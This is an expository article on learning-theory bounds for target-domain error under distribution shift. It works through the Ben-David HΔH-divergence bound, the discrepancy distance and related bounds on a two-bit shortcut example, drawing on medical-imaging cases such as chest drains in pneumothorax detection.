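# Bounds on target-domain error under distribution shift and shortcut learning

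## Source, target and shortcut: the problem to be solved

Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning that deals with classifiers trained on data from one population and used on another. For example, a mail provider may train a spam filter on its present users' messages and install it for a new user, or a company may train a pneumonia detector on X-rays from two hospitals and sell it to a third. The standard guarantees of learning theory do not cover such cases, because they assume that training and later examples come from the same distribution. Researchers in domain adaptation look for upper bounds on the error in the new population that depend on the error in the old one and on how much the two populations differ.

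These bounds are most needed, and easiest to misread, when the training data contain a shortcut. A shortcut is a feature, such as a hospital's marker on an X-ray film, that predicts the label in the training data but not in later data. A classifier that relies on it can score very well on every test its developers run on data like the training data. Determining whether a bound on the error could have revealed the danger requires some definitions.

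### Domains, classifiers and errors

An example consists of an input $x$ (an image, an email, a list of measurements) and a label $y$, which here is always 0 or 1. A classifier is a function $h$ that assigns a label to every input. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, the work on which most later bounds build, define a domain as a pair: a probability distribution $D$ over inputs and a labelling function $f$ that gives, for each input, the probability that its label is 1. The source domain supplies the labelled training data. The target domain is the one in which the classifier will do its work. The source error of $h$ is the probability that $h$ is wrong on a random source example,

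$$\varepsilon_S(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_S}\,|h(x) - f_S(x)|,$$

and the target error $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is the same quantity with the target's distribution and labelling function.

Nobody observes these probabilities directly. The learner has a sample of labelled source examples. In unsupervised domain adaptation, it also has a sample of unlabelled target inputs, such as the new hospital's X-rays before any radiologist has read them. In other settings, the learner has a few target labels as well, or no target data at all.

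The learner picks its classifier from a hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$, for instance all networks of a given architecture. The richer the class, the likelier it is that some member fits the sample by luck. For a finite class and a single domain, Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, give the usual guarantee: with probability $1-\delta$, the true error exceeds the error on $n$ examples by at most

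$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\left(\log|\mathcal{H}| + \log\frac{2}{\delta}\right)}.$$

With 16 classifiers, 1,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 5.7 percentage points.

The formula is useless for a class with infinitely many classifiers, where the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension usually replaces the count. The VC dimension is the largest $n$ for which the class can produce all $2^n$ labellings of some set of $n$ points. For example, a linear classifier in the plane draws a straight line and gives one label to each side. If three points form a triangle, some line separates the 1s from the 0s in each of the eight labellings. No set of four points allows all 16 labellings. If the points form a quadrilateral, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them. If three of the points lie in a row,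 no line separates the middle one from the outer two. So the VC dimension is 3, and for linear classifiers on $D$ measurements it is $D+1$. A finite VC dimension means that a large enough sample gives a reliable estimate of the error of every classifier in the class at once.

### How two domains can differ

The joint probability of input $x$ and label $y$ factors in two ways, $p(x,y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x) = p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$, and Kouw and Loog classify the simple kinds of shift by which factor changes.

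Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs differs between source and target, but $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the full input, stays the same. An example is a survey about overcrowding conducted on a city's main square. People who live in the centre are overrepresented, but a respondent from any given street answers as that street's residents generally would. Weighting each source example by $p_T(x)/p_S(x)$ corrects for the shift and requires no target labels.

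Label shift, which Kouw and Loog call prior shift, changes the proportions of the classes but not the distribution of inputs within each class. For example, a new maintenance policy might make machine faults rarer without changing what a fault looks like. The weights in this case are $p_T(y)/p_S(y)$.

In the remaining case, the relation between input and label changes. Kouw and Loog describe a prognosis task for flu patients in which more outcomes come to count as "complications", so the same patient record now has a different label. Without further assumptions, adapting to such a change requires labelled target data, because estimating $p_T(y \mid x)$ requires target inputs paired with their labels.

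Ben-David and colleagues assume none of the three. They let the labelling rule differ between the domains and assume only that some classifier in the class does reasonably well in both. Their guarantees are therefore relative to that classifier's error, and are weak if that error is large.

### Shortcuts and core features

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the source but predicts it differently, or not at all, in the target. A core feature has the same relation to the label in both. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this by splitting the input into $x = (x^c, x^s)$, where $p(x^c \mid y)$ is equal in the two domains and $p(x^s \mid y)$ is not. By this definition, a feature is a shortcut only with respect to a particular pair of domains.

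Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, who popularized the term "shortcut learning" in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), start instead from what the designer intended. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network learned to classify by location. They had intended it to use shape but, as they point out, no network could have inferred that preference from the training data, because both features fit.

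The best-documented medical case concerns pneumothorax, a collapse of the lung caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which shows up on later X-rays. For *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues had a radiologist review the errors of a standard network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Many of the missed cases had no drain. The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. (The AUC, or AUROC, is the probability that the model scores a random positive image above a random negative one; guessing achieves 0.5.) Since 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected patients already under treatment,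 whereas a detector would be useful for untreated patients, whose lives are at risk.

*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) repeated the finding with an AUC of 0.85 against 0.77. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) measured a smaller gap in a newer vision-language model, 0.840 against 0.812. Their drain labels are questionable, however, since three of the five images they inspected by eye were labelled "no drain" but showed one. A gap between subgroups is also only indirect evidence that a model relies on the drain, because patients with drains may differ from the others in other ways. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) distinguishes a spurious correlation in the data, which a predictor may not use, from the predictor's actual reliance on it, and calls for experiments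 that manipulate the cue or break its link to the label.

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, ran one of the latter kind. They assembled training data in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain and 75% of the other images had none. On test images where drains and pneumothorax always occurred together, an ordinary network reached an AUROC of 0.995. On images where every patient with pneumothorax lacked a drain and every other patient had one, its AUROC fell to 0.23. The test sets were small (100 images in all), but a score that far below 0.5 is hard to explain unless the network was ranking images largely by the drain.

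### The two-bit example

A model with two binary features is enough to show the structure. The label $Y$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability in both domains. A core bit $C$, representing the visible edge of the lung, matches the label with probability 0.9 in both domains. A shortcut bit $A$, representing the drain, matches the label with probability 0.95 in the source and 0.5 in the target. Given the label, $C$ and $A$ are independent.

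The classifier that follows $A$ errs 5% of the time in the source and 50% in the target, while the one that follows $C$ errs 10% of the time in both. Of the 16 possible classifiers on two bits, the one that follows $A$ has the lowest source error, so a learner that minimises source error will choose it however much source data it has.

One might hope that this is covariate shift, for which a remedy exists. To check, consider the inputs on which the two bits disagree. In the source, $C$ is right and $A$ wrong with probability $0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.045$, and $A$ is right and $C$ wrong with probability $0.1 \times 0.95 = 0.095$. Hence

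$$P_S(Y = C \mid C \neq A) = \frac{0.045}{0.045 + 0.095} \approx 0.32.$$

In the target, the two probabilities are $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ and $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$, which gives $0.45/0.50 = 0.90$. The same calculation applies to the remaining inputs, on which the bits agree.

| Input | Share of source | Label equals $C$ in source | Share of target | Label equals $C$ in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
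| $C$ and $A$ agree | 86% | 99.4% | 50% | 90% |
| $C$ and $A$ disagree | 14% | 32% | 50% | 90% |

The probability of the label given the full input changes in both rows, so this is not covariate shift, and weighting inputs by their frequency in the target would not correct for that change. It is not label shift either, because the classes are balanced in both domains and the inputs within each class change. The definition has to refer to the full input because a learner that saw only $C$ would face no shift.

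The examples can also be divided into those where $A$ matches the label and those where it conflicts. Within each group the two domains are identical. They differ only in the proportions of the groups, which are 95 to 5 in the source and 50 to 50 in the target. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) call this kind of change subpopulation shift in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. In Waterbirds, one of their benchmarks, the task is to identify the type of bird in pictures whose background usually, but not always, fits the bird. Ordinary training gave 88.8% accuracy on data like the training data and 32.2% in the worst group.

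### What "absent in the target" can mean

People say loosely that a shortcut is absent in the target, and they may mean any of three situations.

In the two-bit example as it stands, $A$ still varies in the target but is unrelated to the label. Most benchmarks follow this pattern. In Barsbey and colleagues' star-and-moon data, for example, the shortcut conflicts with the label in 10% of the training images and 50% of the test images. Every input that occurs in the target also occurs in the source, with misleading labels.

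The feature may instead be constant or missing in the target. For example, no one has a drain in a ward where no patient has been treated yet. A classifier that follows $A$ then predicts that every patient is healthy, so its error equals the proportion who are ill. That is 50% with balanced classes but only 1% if one patient in a hundred is ill, even though the classifier misses every case. Similarly, the feature may take a value that never occurred in the source. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) pooled chest X-rays from two hospital systems, one with pneumonia in 34.2% of its X-rays and the other in 1.2%. Ranking the X-rays by hospital system alone achieved an AUC of 0.861. The network trained on the pooled data achieved 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems but 0.815 at a third, where recognising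 the characteristics of the first two was no help. When Zech and colleagues equalised the pneumonia rates in the training data, they no longer found a significant drop at the third system.

Finally, the relation between $A$ and the label can be reversed, as in Kina and Petersen's second test set. If $A$ matches the label only 5% of the time in the target, the classifier that follows $A$ errs 95% of the time, far worse than guessing. A reversed shortcut is still informative, because someone who knew of the reversal could predict the opposite of $A$ and err only 5% of the time, which beats $C$.

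The theory treats these situations differently because its bounds depend on what changes in the inputs and on the joint error $\lambda$, the smallest sum of source and target error that a single classifier in the class can reach. In the table, the class contains all 16 classifiers. In the source, $A$ equals 1 in half the inputs, and the two bits disagree in 14% of all inputs.

| $A$ in the target | Inputs with $A=1$ | Inputs where $C$ and $A$ disagree | Target error of following $A$ | Joint error $\lambda$ |
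|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the label | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.20 |
| Constant at 0 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.175 |
| Reversed (matches 5%) | 50% | 86% | 95% | 0.20 |

Counting how often $A$ occurs reveals a constant shortcut but not the other two, which require looking at $A$ and $C$ together. The joint error in the middle row is slightly lower because of a compromise rule that predicts 1 if either bit is 1. This rule has an error of 7.5% in the source, where the shortcut helps, and 10% in the target, where the rule is equivalent to predicting $C$.

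### The choices to make

The basic bound on such a classifier's target error, from Ben-David and colleagues, is the sum of its source error, $\lambda$ and half of the HΔH-divergence. This divergence is twice the largest gap, over pairs of classifiers in the class, between how often they disagree on the source and on the target. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), a meaningful bound needs both a term for the change in the inputs and a term for the change in the labelling. Bounds differ in how they express these two terms, and a correct bound can still be vacuous, meaning that the error it guarantees is no lower than that of guessing.

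Ben-David and colleagues first measure the divergence between source and target with the L1 distance, which compares the probabilities that the two distributions assign to every possible set of inputs. They then drop it because it cannot be estimated from finite samples for arbitrary distributions, and because many of the sets it compares do not correspond to any mistake that a classifier in the hypothesis class could make. The HΔH-divergence avoids both problems when the hypothesis class has finite VC dimension.

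Some assumption about the labels is also necessary. The usual one, covariate shift, is false in the two-bit example. If we knew that $A$ matches the label half the time in the target, we could reproduce the target distribution exactly by weighting the source examples in which $A$ conflicts with the label by $0.5/0.05 = 10$ and the rest by about 0.53, but we can't determine that frequency from the source sample alone.

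More data may supply the missing information, whether as a few target labels, training data from several environments in which the shortcut varies in strength, or annotations of the shortcut itself. Kina and Petersen used annotations to recalibrate the scores of patients with and without drains separately. This raised the AUROC on the reversed images from 0.23 to 0.73 without retraining the network, but the method requires knowing whether each new patient's film shows a drain.

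## Deriving the basic bound on target error

A classifier can do worse in the target domain than in the source domain because the inputs are different or because the same inputs have different labels. The simplest bound on target error is the source error plus a separate measure of each change.

### A first bound from the L1 distance

Ben-David and colleagues begin by measuring the change in the inputs with the L1 distance,

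$$d_1(D_S, D_T) = 2 \sup_{B} \left| P_S(B) - P_T(B) \right|,$$

where $P_S(B)$ is the probability that a source input falls in the set $B$, and the supremum (sup) is the largest value that the gap reaches or approaches over all sets of inputs. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that share no inputs. For the change in the labels, they take the average gap between the two labelling functions. Their Theorem 1 holds for every classifier $h$:

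$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + d_1(D_S, D_T) + \min\left\{\mathbb{E}_{D_S}|f_S(x) - f_T(x)|,\ \mathbb{E}_{D_T}|f_S(x) - f_T(x)|\right\}.$$

The proof changes the source into the target in two steps. The first step relabels the source inputs by the target's rule, which changes the error of $h$ by at most the average gap between the two rules on source inputs. The second step replaces the source inputs with target inputs and keeps the target's rule, which changes the error by at most $d_1$. Taking the steps in the opposite order gives the average gap on target inputs instead, so the bound holds with the smaller of the two averages.

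In the two-bit example, the probability that the label equals $C$ differs between the domains by 0.094 where the bits agree and by 0.579 where they disagree. The average gap is $0.86 \times 0.094 + 0.14 \times 0.579 \approx 0.16$ on source inputs and 0.34 on target inputs. The two input distributions differ most on the set where $C$ and $A$ disagree, which has probability 0.14 in the source and 0.50 in the target, so $d_1 = 2 \times 0.36 = 0.72$. For the classifier that follows the shortcut, the bound is $0.05 + 0.72 + 0.16 = 0.93$, while the true target error is 0.50.

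Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2* of a short course on transfer learning, avoid much of that excess by proving the same theorem with the total variation distance, which is half of $d_1$. Half is enough because probabilities sum to 1, so whatever probability the target adds to some inputs it takes away from others, and only the added part can raise the error. This lowers the bound to $0.05 + 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.57$.

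Even with the corrected constant, the L1 distance has the two defects that led Ben-David and colleagues to abandon it. One is that it is hard to estimate from samples. For example, two samples of X-rays will hardly ever share an identical image, even if both come from the same hospital. If $B$ is the set of images in the first sample, it contains all of that sample and none of the second. The L1 distance between the samples is therefore 2, the maximum, whether or not the hospitals differ.

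The L1 distance counts differences between domains that no classifier in the class can use. Suppose, for example, that each classifier takes only a patient's age in days as input and predicts disease above some cut-off. The source consists of 1,000 patients whose ages are the even numbers from 0 to 1,998, and the target consists of 1,000 patients whose ages are the odd numbers from 1 to 1,999. The L1 distance is 2, because the set of even numbers separates the domains perfectly. But two cut-offs disagree only on the ages between them, and the shares of the two populations in any such range differ by at most one in a thousand.

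### The HΔH-divergence and the joint error

The remedy is to compare the two distributions only on sets where two classifiers in the class disagree. Write $\varepsilon_S(h, h')$ for the probability that $h$ and $h'$ give different labels to a random source input, and $\varepsilon_T(h, h')$ for the same probability in the target. The HΔH-divergence is

$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) = 2 \sup_{h, h' \in \mathcal{H}} \left| \varepsilon_S(h, h') - \varepsilon_T(h, h') \right|.$$

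The $\Delta$ is the usual sign for a symmetric difference. $h$ and $h'$ disagree on the inputs that belong to exactly one of the two sets they label 1.

The HΔH-divergence can't exceed the L1 distance, because its supremum runs over fewer sets. With the age cut-offs, the divergence is 0.002, while the L1 distance is 2. If the hypothesis class has finite VC dimension, unlabelled samples are enough to estimate the divergence. Feng and Tian leave out the factor of 2, so their divergence is half the one used here.

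The remaining definition concerns the labels. Let $h^*$ be the classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ with the smallest sum of source and target error. Ben-David and colleagues call it the ideal joint hypothesis, and its combined error is the joint error

$$\lambda = \varepsilon_S(h^*) + \varepsilon_T(h^*) = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \left[\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h)\right].$$

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* interprets $\lambda$ as a measure of the capacity to adapt. A large $\lambda$ means that no single classifier in the class has low error on both domains, but the source data can still be useful. *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation* (Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a target that reverses every source label. If the inputs have the same distribution in both domains, every classifier's source and target errors add up to 1, so $\lambda = 1$. Someone who knew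 of the reversal could still train on the source and flip every prediction.

### The proof

The basic bound, in the version that assumes the true distributions are known, states that for every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2} d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda.$$

Theorem 2 of Ben-David and colleagues adds a term for estimating the divergence from samples. The proof has five lines:

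$$
\begin{aligned}
\varepsilon_T(h) &\le \varepsilon_T(h^*) + \varepsilon_T(h, h^*) && (1)\\
&\le \varepsilon_T(h^*) + \varepsilon_S(h, h^*) + \left|\varepsilon_T(h, h^*) - \varepsilon_S(h, h^*)\right| && (2)\\
&\le \varepsilon_T(h^*) + \varepsilon_S(h, h^*) + \tfrac{1}{2} d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) && (3)\\
&\le \varepsilon_T(h^*) + \varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*) + \tfrac{1}{2} d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) && (4)\\
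&= \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2} d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda. && (5)
\end{aligned}
$$

Line (1) is the triangle inequality for classification error, applied in the target. If $h$ is wrong on an example, then either $h^*$ is wrong on it too, or $h$ and $h^*$ disagree. So the error of $h$ is at most the error of $h^*$ plus the rate of disagreement. (Feng and Tian's slides have an equals sign at this step, which should be ≤.)

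Line (2) replaces the disagreement rate in the target with the rate in the source and adds the absolute difference between the two in case the source rate is lower.

Line (3) uses the supremum in the divergence, which is taken over the gaps for all pairs of hypotheses in $\mathcal{H}$. Since $h$ and $h^*$ both belong to $\mathcal{H}$, their gap is at most this supremum.

Line (4) applies the triangle inequality again, this time in the source domain. Where $h$ and $h^*$ disagree, one of them must be wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their source errors. Line (5) combines the source and target errors of $h^*$ into $\lambda$.

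Measuring the target error of $h$ directly requires target labels, so the proof compares $h$ with $h^*$ instead. Comparing two classifiers requires only inputs, since we can check whether they agree on an X-ray without knowing its label. This leaves $\lambda$ as the only term in the bound that depends on target labels.

### What the proof assumes

The proof needs an error measure that satisfies the triangle inequality. The probability of a wrong label satisfies it. Ben-David and colleagues note that other losses lead to other forms of the bound. The proof also needs $h$ and $h^*$ to belong to the class over which the divergence takes its supremum. If a developer computes the divergence for linear classifiers and then deploys a deep network, the theorem does not cover the network.

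The bound holds for any two labelling functions $f_S$ and $f_T$, so it does not assume covariate shift and applies to the two-bit example.

The inequality holds even if the source doesn't cover every input that occurs in the target. Reweighting by $p_T(x)/p_S(x)$ fails where $p_S(x)$ is zero, but the divergence always stays between 0 and 2. The inequality also holds for all classifiers $h$ in the class at once, including one that the learner chose after looking at the data.

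The bound does not require a small $\lambda$ either, although it is not useful when $\lambda$ is large. Lines (1) to (4) hold with any classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ as $h^*$, and the minimiser of the combined error gives the lowest bound. Feng and Tian instead choose the classifier with the lowest target error. If a learner minimises source error, its target error is then at most the lowest achievable target error, plus twice the source error of the classifier that achieves it, plus half the HΔH-divergence. In the two-bit example this bound equals $0.10 + 2 \times 0.10 + 0.36 = 0.66$.

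This generality makes the basic bound loose even when nothing changes between the domains. Suppose the shortcut in the two-bit example were as strong in the target as in the source. The divergence would be 0, but following $A$ would still err 5% of the time in each domain, so $\lambda$ would be 0.10. The basic bound would then be 0.15 for a classifier whose true error is 0.05, whereas Theorem 1 would give exactly 0.05. Feng and Tian ask whether the newer bound improves on the older one. They answer that it has a sharper term for the change in the inputs, but that its other term mixes the two kinds of shift and its constant is worse when there is no shift.

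### The terms in the two-bit example

The class consists of all 16 classifiers on two bits. Any set of the four possible inputs is the disagreement set of some pair, so restricting attention to disagreements excludes nothing here, and the HΔH-divergence equals the L1 distance. The largest gap occurs for the pair in which one classifier follows $C$ and the other follows $A$. They disagree on 14% of source inputs and 50% of target inputs, so

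$$\tfrac{1}{2} d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} = 0.50 - 0.14 = 0.36.$$

We can find $\lambda$ by choosing, for each input, the prediction that adds less to the sum of the source and target errors. That prediction is $C$ on all four inputs. For example, when $C = 1$ and $A = 0$, predicting 1 adds 0.0475 to the source error and 0.025 to the target error, while predicting 0 adds 0.0225 and 0.225. So $h^*$ predicts $C$ and has an error of 0.10 on each domain, which gives $\lambda = 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20$.

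The bound is $0.05 + 0.36 + 0.20 = 0.61$ for the classifier that uses the shortcut and $0.10 + 0.36 + 0.20 = 0.66$ for the one that uses the core feature. Their true target errors are 0.50 and 0.10, respectively. Both bounds are vacuous because they exceed 0.50, the error rate of random guessing.

Evaluating the proof line by line shows where the slack arises.

| Stage of the proof | Following $A$ | Following $C$ |
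|---|---|---|
| True target error | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Line (1), triangle inequality in the target | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Line (3), supremum | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Lines (4) and (5), triangle inequality in the source | 0.61 | 0.66 |

For the shortcut classifier, taking the supremum does not loosen the bound, because that classifier and $h^*$ are the pair with the largest gap. The core classifier is $h^*$ itself, so its disagreement with $h^*$ is zero in both domains. Yet line (3) adds 0.36 to its bound for a disagreement between two other predictions, and line (4) adds a further 0.20 to bound a disagreement rate that is zero.

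### Why the bound prefers the shortcut

Once the two domains and the class are fixed, the divergence and $\lambda$ are constants. They have the same value for every classifier, so for any two members of the class

$$\text{bound}(h) - \text{bound}(h') = \varepsilon_S(h) - \varepsilon_S(h').$$

Minimising the bound is therefore the same as minimising source error. In the two-bit example, this selects the shortcut classifier, whose bound is 0.05 lower than the core classifier's but whose target error is 0.40 higher. Both bounds hold, but ranking the classifiers by them gives the wrong order. More source data or more unlabelled target data would not change the ranking, because the figures above were already calculated with perfect knowledge of both distributions.

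The table shows that the step introducing the supremum is responsible. At line (1), the core classifier still has the lower value, 0.10 against 0.60, but evaluating that line requires knowing $h^*$ and its target error. The supremum removes the need to know which pair of classifiers matters by using the worst pair for every classifier. This is reasonable for a guarantee about the whole class, but it removes the information that would distinguish one classifier from another.

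A high bound is also not evidence of a high error. The core classifier has the higher bound of the two, yet its error is the same in both domains. A developer who sees a bound of 0.66 can conclude only that this argument doesn't rule out a high target error.

The same calculation covers the other two situations in which a shortcut is "absent" from the target.

| $A$ in the target | Half the divergence | $\lambda$ | Following $A$: bound (true error) | Following $C$: bound (true error) |
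|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the label | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.61 (0.50) | 0.66 (0.10) |
| Constant at 0 | 0.50 | 0.175 | 0.725 (0.50) | 0.775 (0.10) |
| Reversed (matches 5%) | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.97 (0.95) | 1.02 (0.10) |

With a reversed shortcut, $C$ and $A$ disagree on 86% of target inputs, so half the divergence is $0.86 - 0.14 = 0.72$. The bound for the shortcut classifier is nearly exact, so no general improvement of the theorem could lower it much in this case. The bound for the core classifier exceeds 1, so it rules out no possible error rate. The bounds rank the two classifiers in the wrong order in all three rows.

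The bound is also informative for milder shifts. If $A$ matches the label with probability $t$ in the target, half the divergence is $0.8\,(0.95 - t)$ for $t$ up to 0.95, and $\lambda$ stays at 0.20 for $t$ up to 0.85. In that range, the bound for following $A$ is

$$0.05 + 0.8\,(0.95 - t) + 0.20,$$

against a true error of $1 - t$. It falls below 0.5 once $t$ exceeds about 0.64. A shortcut that weakens from 95% to 80%, for instance, gives a bound of 0.37 and a true error of 0.20. The guarantee then means something, although it still favours the shortcut over the core feature, whose bound is 0.42 and whose error is 0.10.

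### From representations to the journal version

The theorem was first a result about representations, the features that a model computes before it classifies. In 2006, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, assumed that the same rule labels the raw inputs in both domains, and bounded the target error of classifiers that see only a fixed representation. Even under that assumption, the relation between features and labels can differ between domains. For example, a full X-ray might determine the diagnosis by the same rule in every population, while two binary features extracted from it leave the diagnosis uncertain to a degree that depends on the patients in the population.

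They tested the idea on a program that labels words with their parts of speech. The source was about 100 labelled sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, and the target was biomedical abstracts. With the original features, the training loss was 0.003, but the estimated distance between the domains was 1.796 out of a possible 2, and the target error was 25.3%. Random projections of those features cut the distance to 0.223 but destroyed useful information, raising the loss to 0.254 and the error to 56.1%. A third representation, which described features by how often they co-occur with features common to both domains, had a loss of 0.07, a distance of 0.211 and the lowest error, 21.6%. This fits the theory, under which both the loss and the distance should be low, but the test compared only three representations and the distances were approximate.

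The two-bit example exposes a mistake in the 2006 theorem. The theorem's distance compared how often a single classifier outputs 1 in each domain, but the proof requires comparing how often two classifiers disagree. Take the six classifiers that use at most one bit: the two constants, $C$, $A$ and their opposites. Each outputs 1 equally often in the source and the target, so the 2006 distance is 0. With unlimited data, the theorem would bound the target error of following $A$ by $0.05 + 0 + 0.20 = 0.25$, but the actual error is 0.50. Blitzer and colleagues substituted the HΔH-divergence a year later, which restores the bound of 0.61, and described the change as "a small correction". The 2010 journal article kept this form and, like the 2007 paper, allowed the two domains to have different labelling rules.

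In 2006, Ben-David and colleagues acknowledged that a labelling function could agree with some classifier in the class on the source but differ greatly from every classifier in the class on the target. They believed that this would not happen in realistic problems with a sufficiently rich class, because the labelling function would be "similarly simple" in both domains. A shortcut can lead to high target error even when that belief holds. In the two-bit example, the simple rule of following $C$ errs only 10% of the time in each domain, but a learner that minimises source error does not choose it.

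The choice of representation can also make the bound penalize a shortcut, because changing what the classifier sees changes the divergence and $\lambda$. If the representation keeps only $C$, the divergence is 0, $\lambda$ is 0.20 and the bound for following $C$ drops from 0.66 to 0.30. If it keeps only $A$, the divergence is again 0, because $A$ equals 1 half the time in both domains, but $\lambda$ rises to $0.05 + 0.50 = 0.55$ and the bound for following $A$ is 0.60. The bound now ranks the two classifiers correctly, but only because of $\lambda$, which no one can compute without target labels.

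## Choosing how to measure the difference between domains

In the two-bit example, the basic bound adds 0.36 to every classifier's source error for the change in the inputs, and uses $\lambda$ to account for the change in the labels. Later work replaces one or both of these terms. The replacements cover more kinds of prediction and are sometimes much tighter, but most of them still favour the shortcut.

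### The discrepancy distance

The HΔH-divergence counts disagreements, so it suits predictions that are simply right or wrong. A model that predicts the length of a hospital stay needs a loss that reflects how far off the prediction is. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, therefore defined the discrepancy distance for any loss $L$:

$$\mathrm{disc}_L(D_S, D_T) = \max_{h, h' \in \mathcal{H}} \left| \mathbb{E}_{D_S} L(h(x), h'(x)) - \mathbb{E}_{D_T} L(h(x), h'(x)) \right|.$$

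If $L$ is 1 for different labels and 0 for equal ones, this is half the HΔH-divergence.

Their bound also has a different remainder. Let $h_S^*$ be the best classifier in the class for the source and $h_T^*$ the best for the target. For a loss that is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality,

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_T(h_T^*) + \varepsilon_S(h, h_S^*) + \mathrm{disc}_L(D_S, D_T) + \varepsilon_S(h_S^*, h_T^*).$$

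To prove it, start from the fact that the target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h_T^*$ plus the disagreement between $h$ and $h_T^*$ on target inputs. Measuring that disagreement on source inputs instead changes it by at most the discrepancy. On source inputs, the disagreement between $h$ and $h_T^*$ is at most the disagreement between $h$ and $h_S^*$ plus that between $h_S^*$ and $h_T^*$. (The proof printed in the paper takes another route and ends with the last term measured on target inputs, where it can be larger. The route above gives the theorem as stated.)

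Absolute error meets both conditions on the loss. Squared error does not, because the loss between 0 and 2 is 4, while the losses from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2.

The new remainder tightens the basic bound somewhat. Suppose the class contains a single classifier that errs 10% of the time in both domains. The basic bound includes its error three times and gives 0.30, while the new bound gives 0.10. If the shortcut in the two-bit example were as strong in the target as in the source, the new bound for following $A$ would equal the true error, 0.05, while the basic bound would be 0.15.

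When the shortcut breaks, the best source classifier follows $A$, the best target classifier follows $C$, and the two disagree on 14% of source inputs. For following $A$, the new bound is $0.10 + 0 + 0.36 + 0.14 = 0.60$, slightly lower than the basic bound of 0.61. For following $C$, it is $0.10 + 0.14 + 0.36 + 0.14 = 0.74$, higher than the basic bound of 0.66. Mansour and colleagues point out that neither bound is always lower than the other. Here the new bound favours the shortcut more strongly because it penalises disagreement with the best source classifier, which is the shortcut itself.

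The discrepancy also bounds how much a learning algorithm loses by training on the source instead of the target. For regularized kernel methods such as support vector machines, the losses of the two resulting models differ by at most a constant times the square root of the ratio of discrepancy to regularization strength. This guarantee is strong because it holds for every input, not just on average. But it assumes that the two labelling functions coincide on the source sample, which a shortcut prevents. A version for squared loss allows the labelling functions to differ and adds a term that grows with the gap between them.

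### Fixing the classifier under evaluation

The basic bound ranks the two classifiers wrongly because it uses the worst pair in the class for both of them. An obvious repair is to hold the classifier $h$ fixed and vary only its competitor:

$$d_h = \sup_{h' \in \mathcal{H}} \left[ \varepsilon_T(h, h') - \varepsilon_S(h, h') \right].$$

The basic proof still holds with $d_h$ in place of half the HΔH-divergence, because it uses only pairs of hypotheses that include $h$ and only has to bound an increase in disagreement from source to target. The new term is never larger than the old one. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues proposed the margin disparity discrepancy, which applies the same idea with a margin loss, so it accounts for how confidently a classifier prefers one label.

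Fixing the classifier does not help in the two-bit example. For the classifier that follows $A$, the worst competitor follows $C$. For the classifier that follows $C$, the worst competitor follows $A$. The inputs on which they disagree are the same in both cases, so

$$d_A = d_C = 0.50 - 0.14 = 0.36,$$

and the bounds stay at 0.61 and 0.66. The value for following $C$ falls only if we remove the classifier that follows $A$ from the class. It then drops to 0.18, and it reaches 0 if we remove every classifier that uses $A$, but choosing what to remove requires knowing that $A$ is the shortcut.

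Other work measures the same disagreements with an f-divergence, which compares two distributions by averaging a convex function of the ratio of their probabilities:

$$D_\phi(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_Q\left[\phi\left(\frac{P}{Q}\right)\right], \qquad \phi(1) = 0.$$

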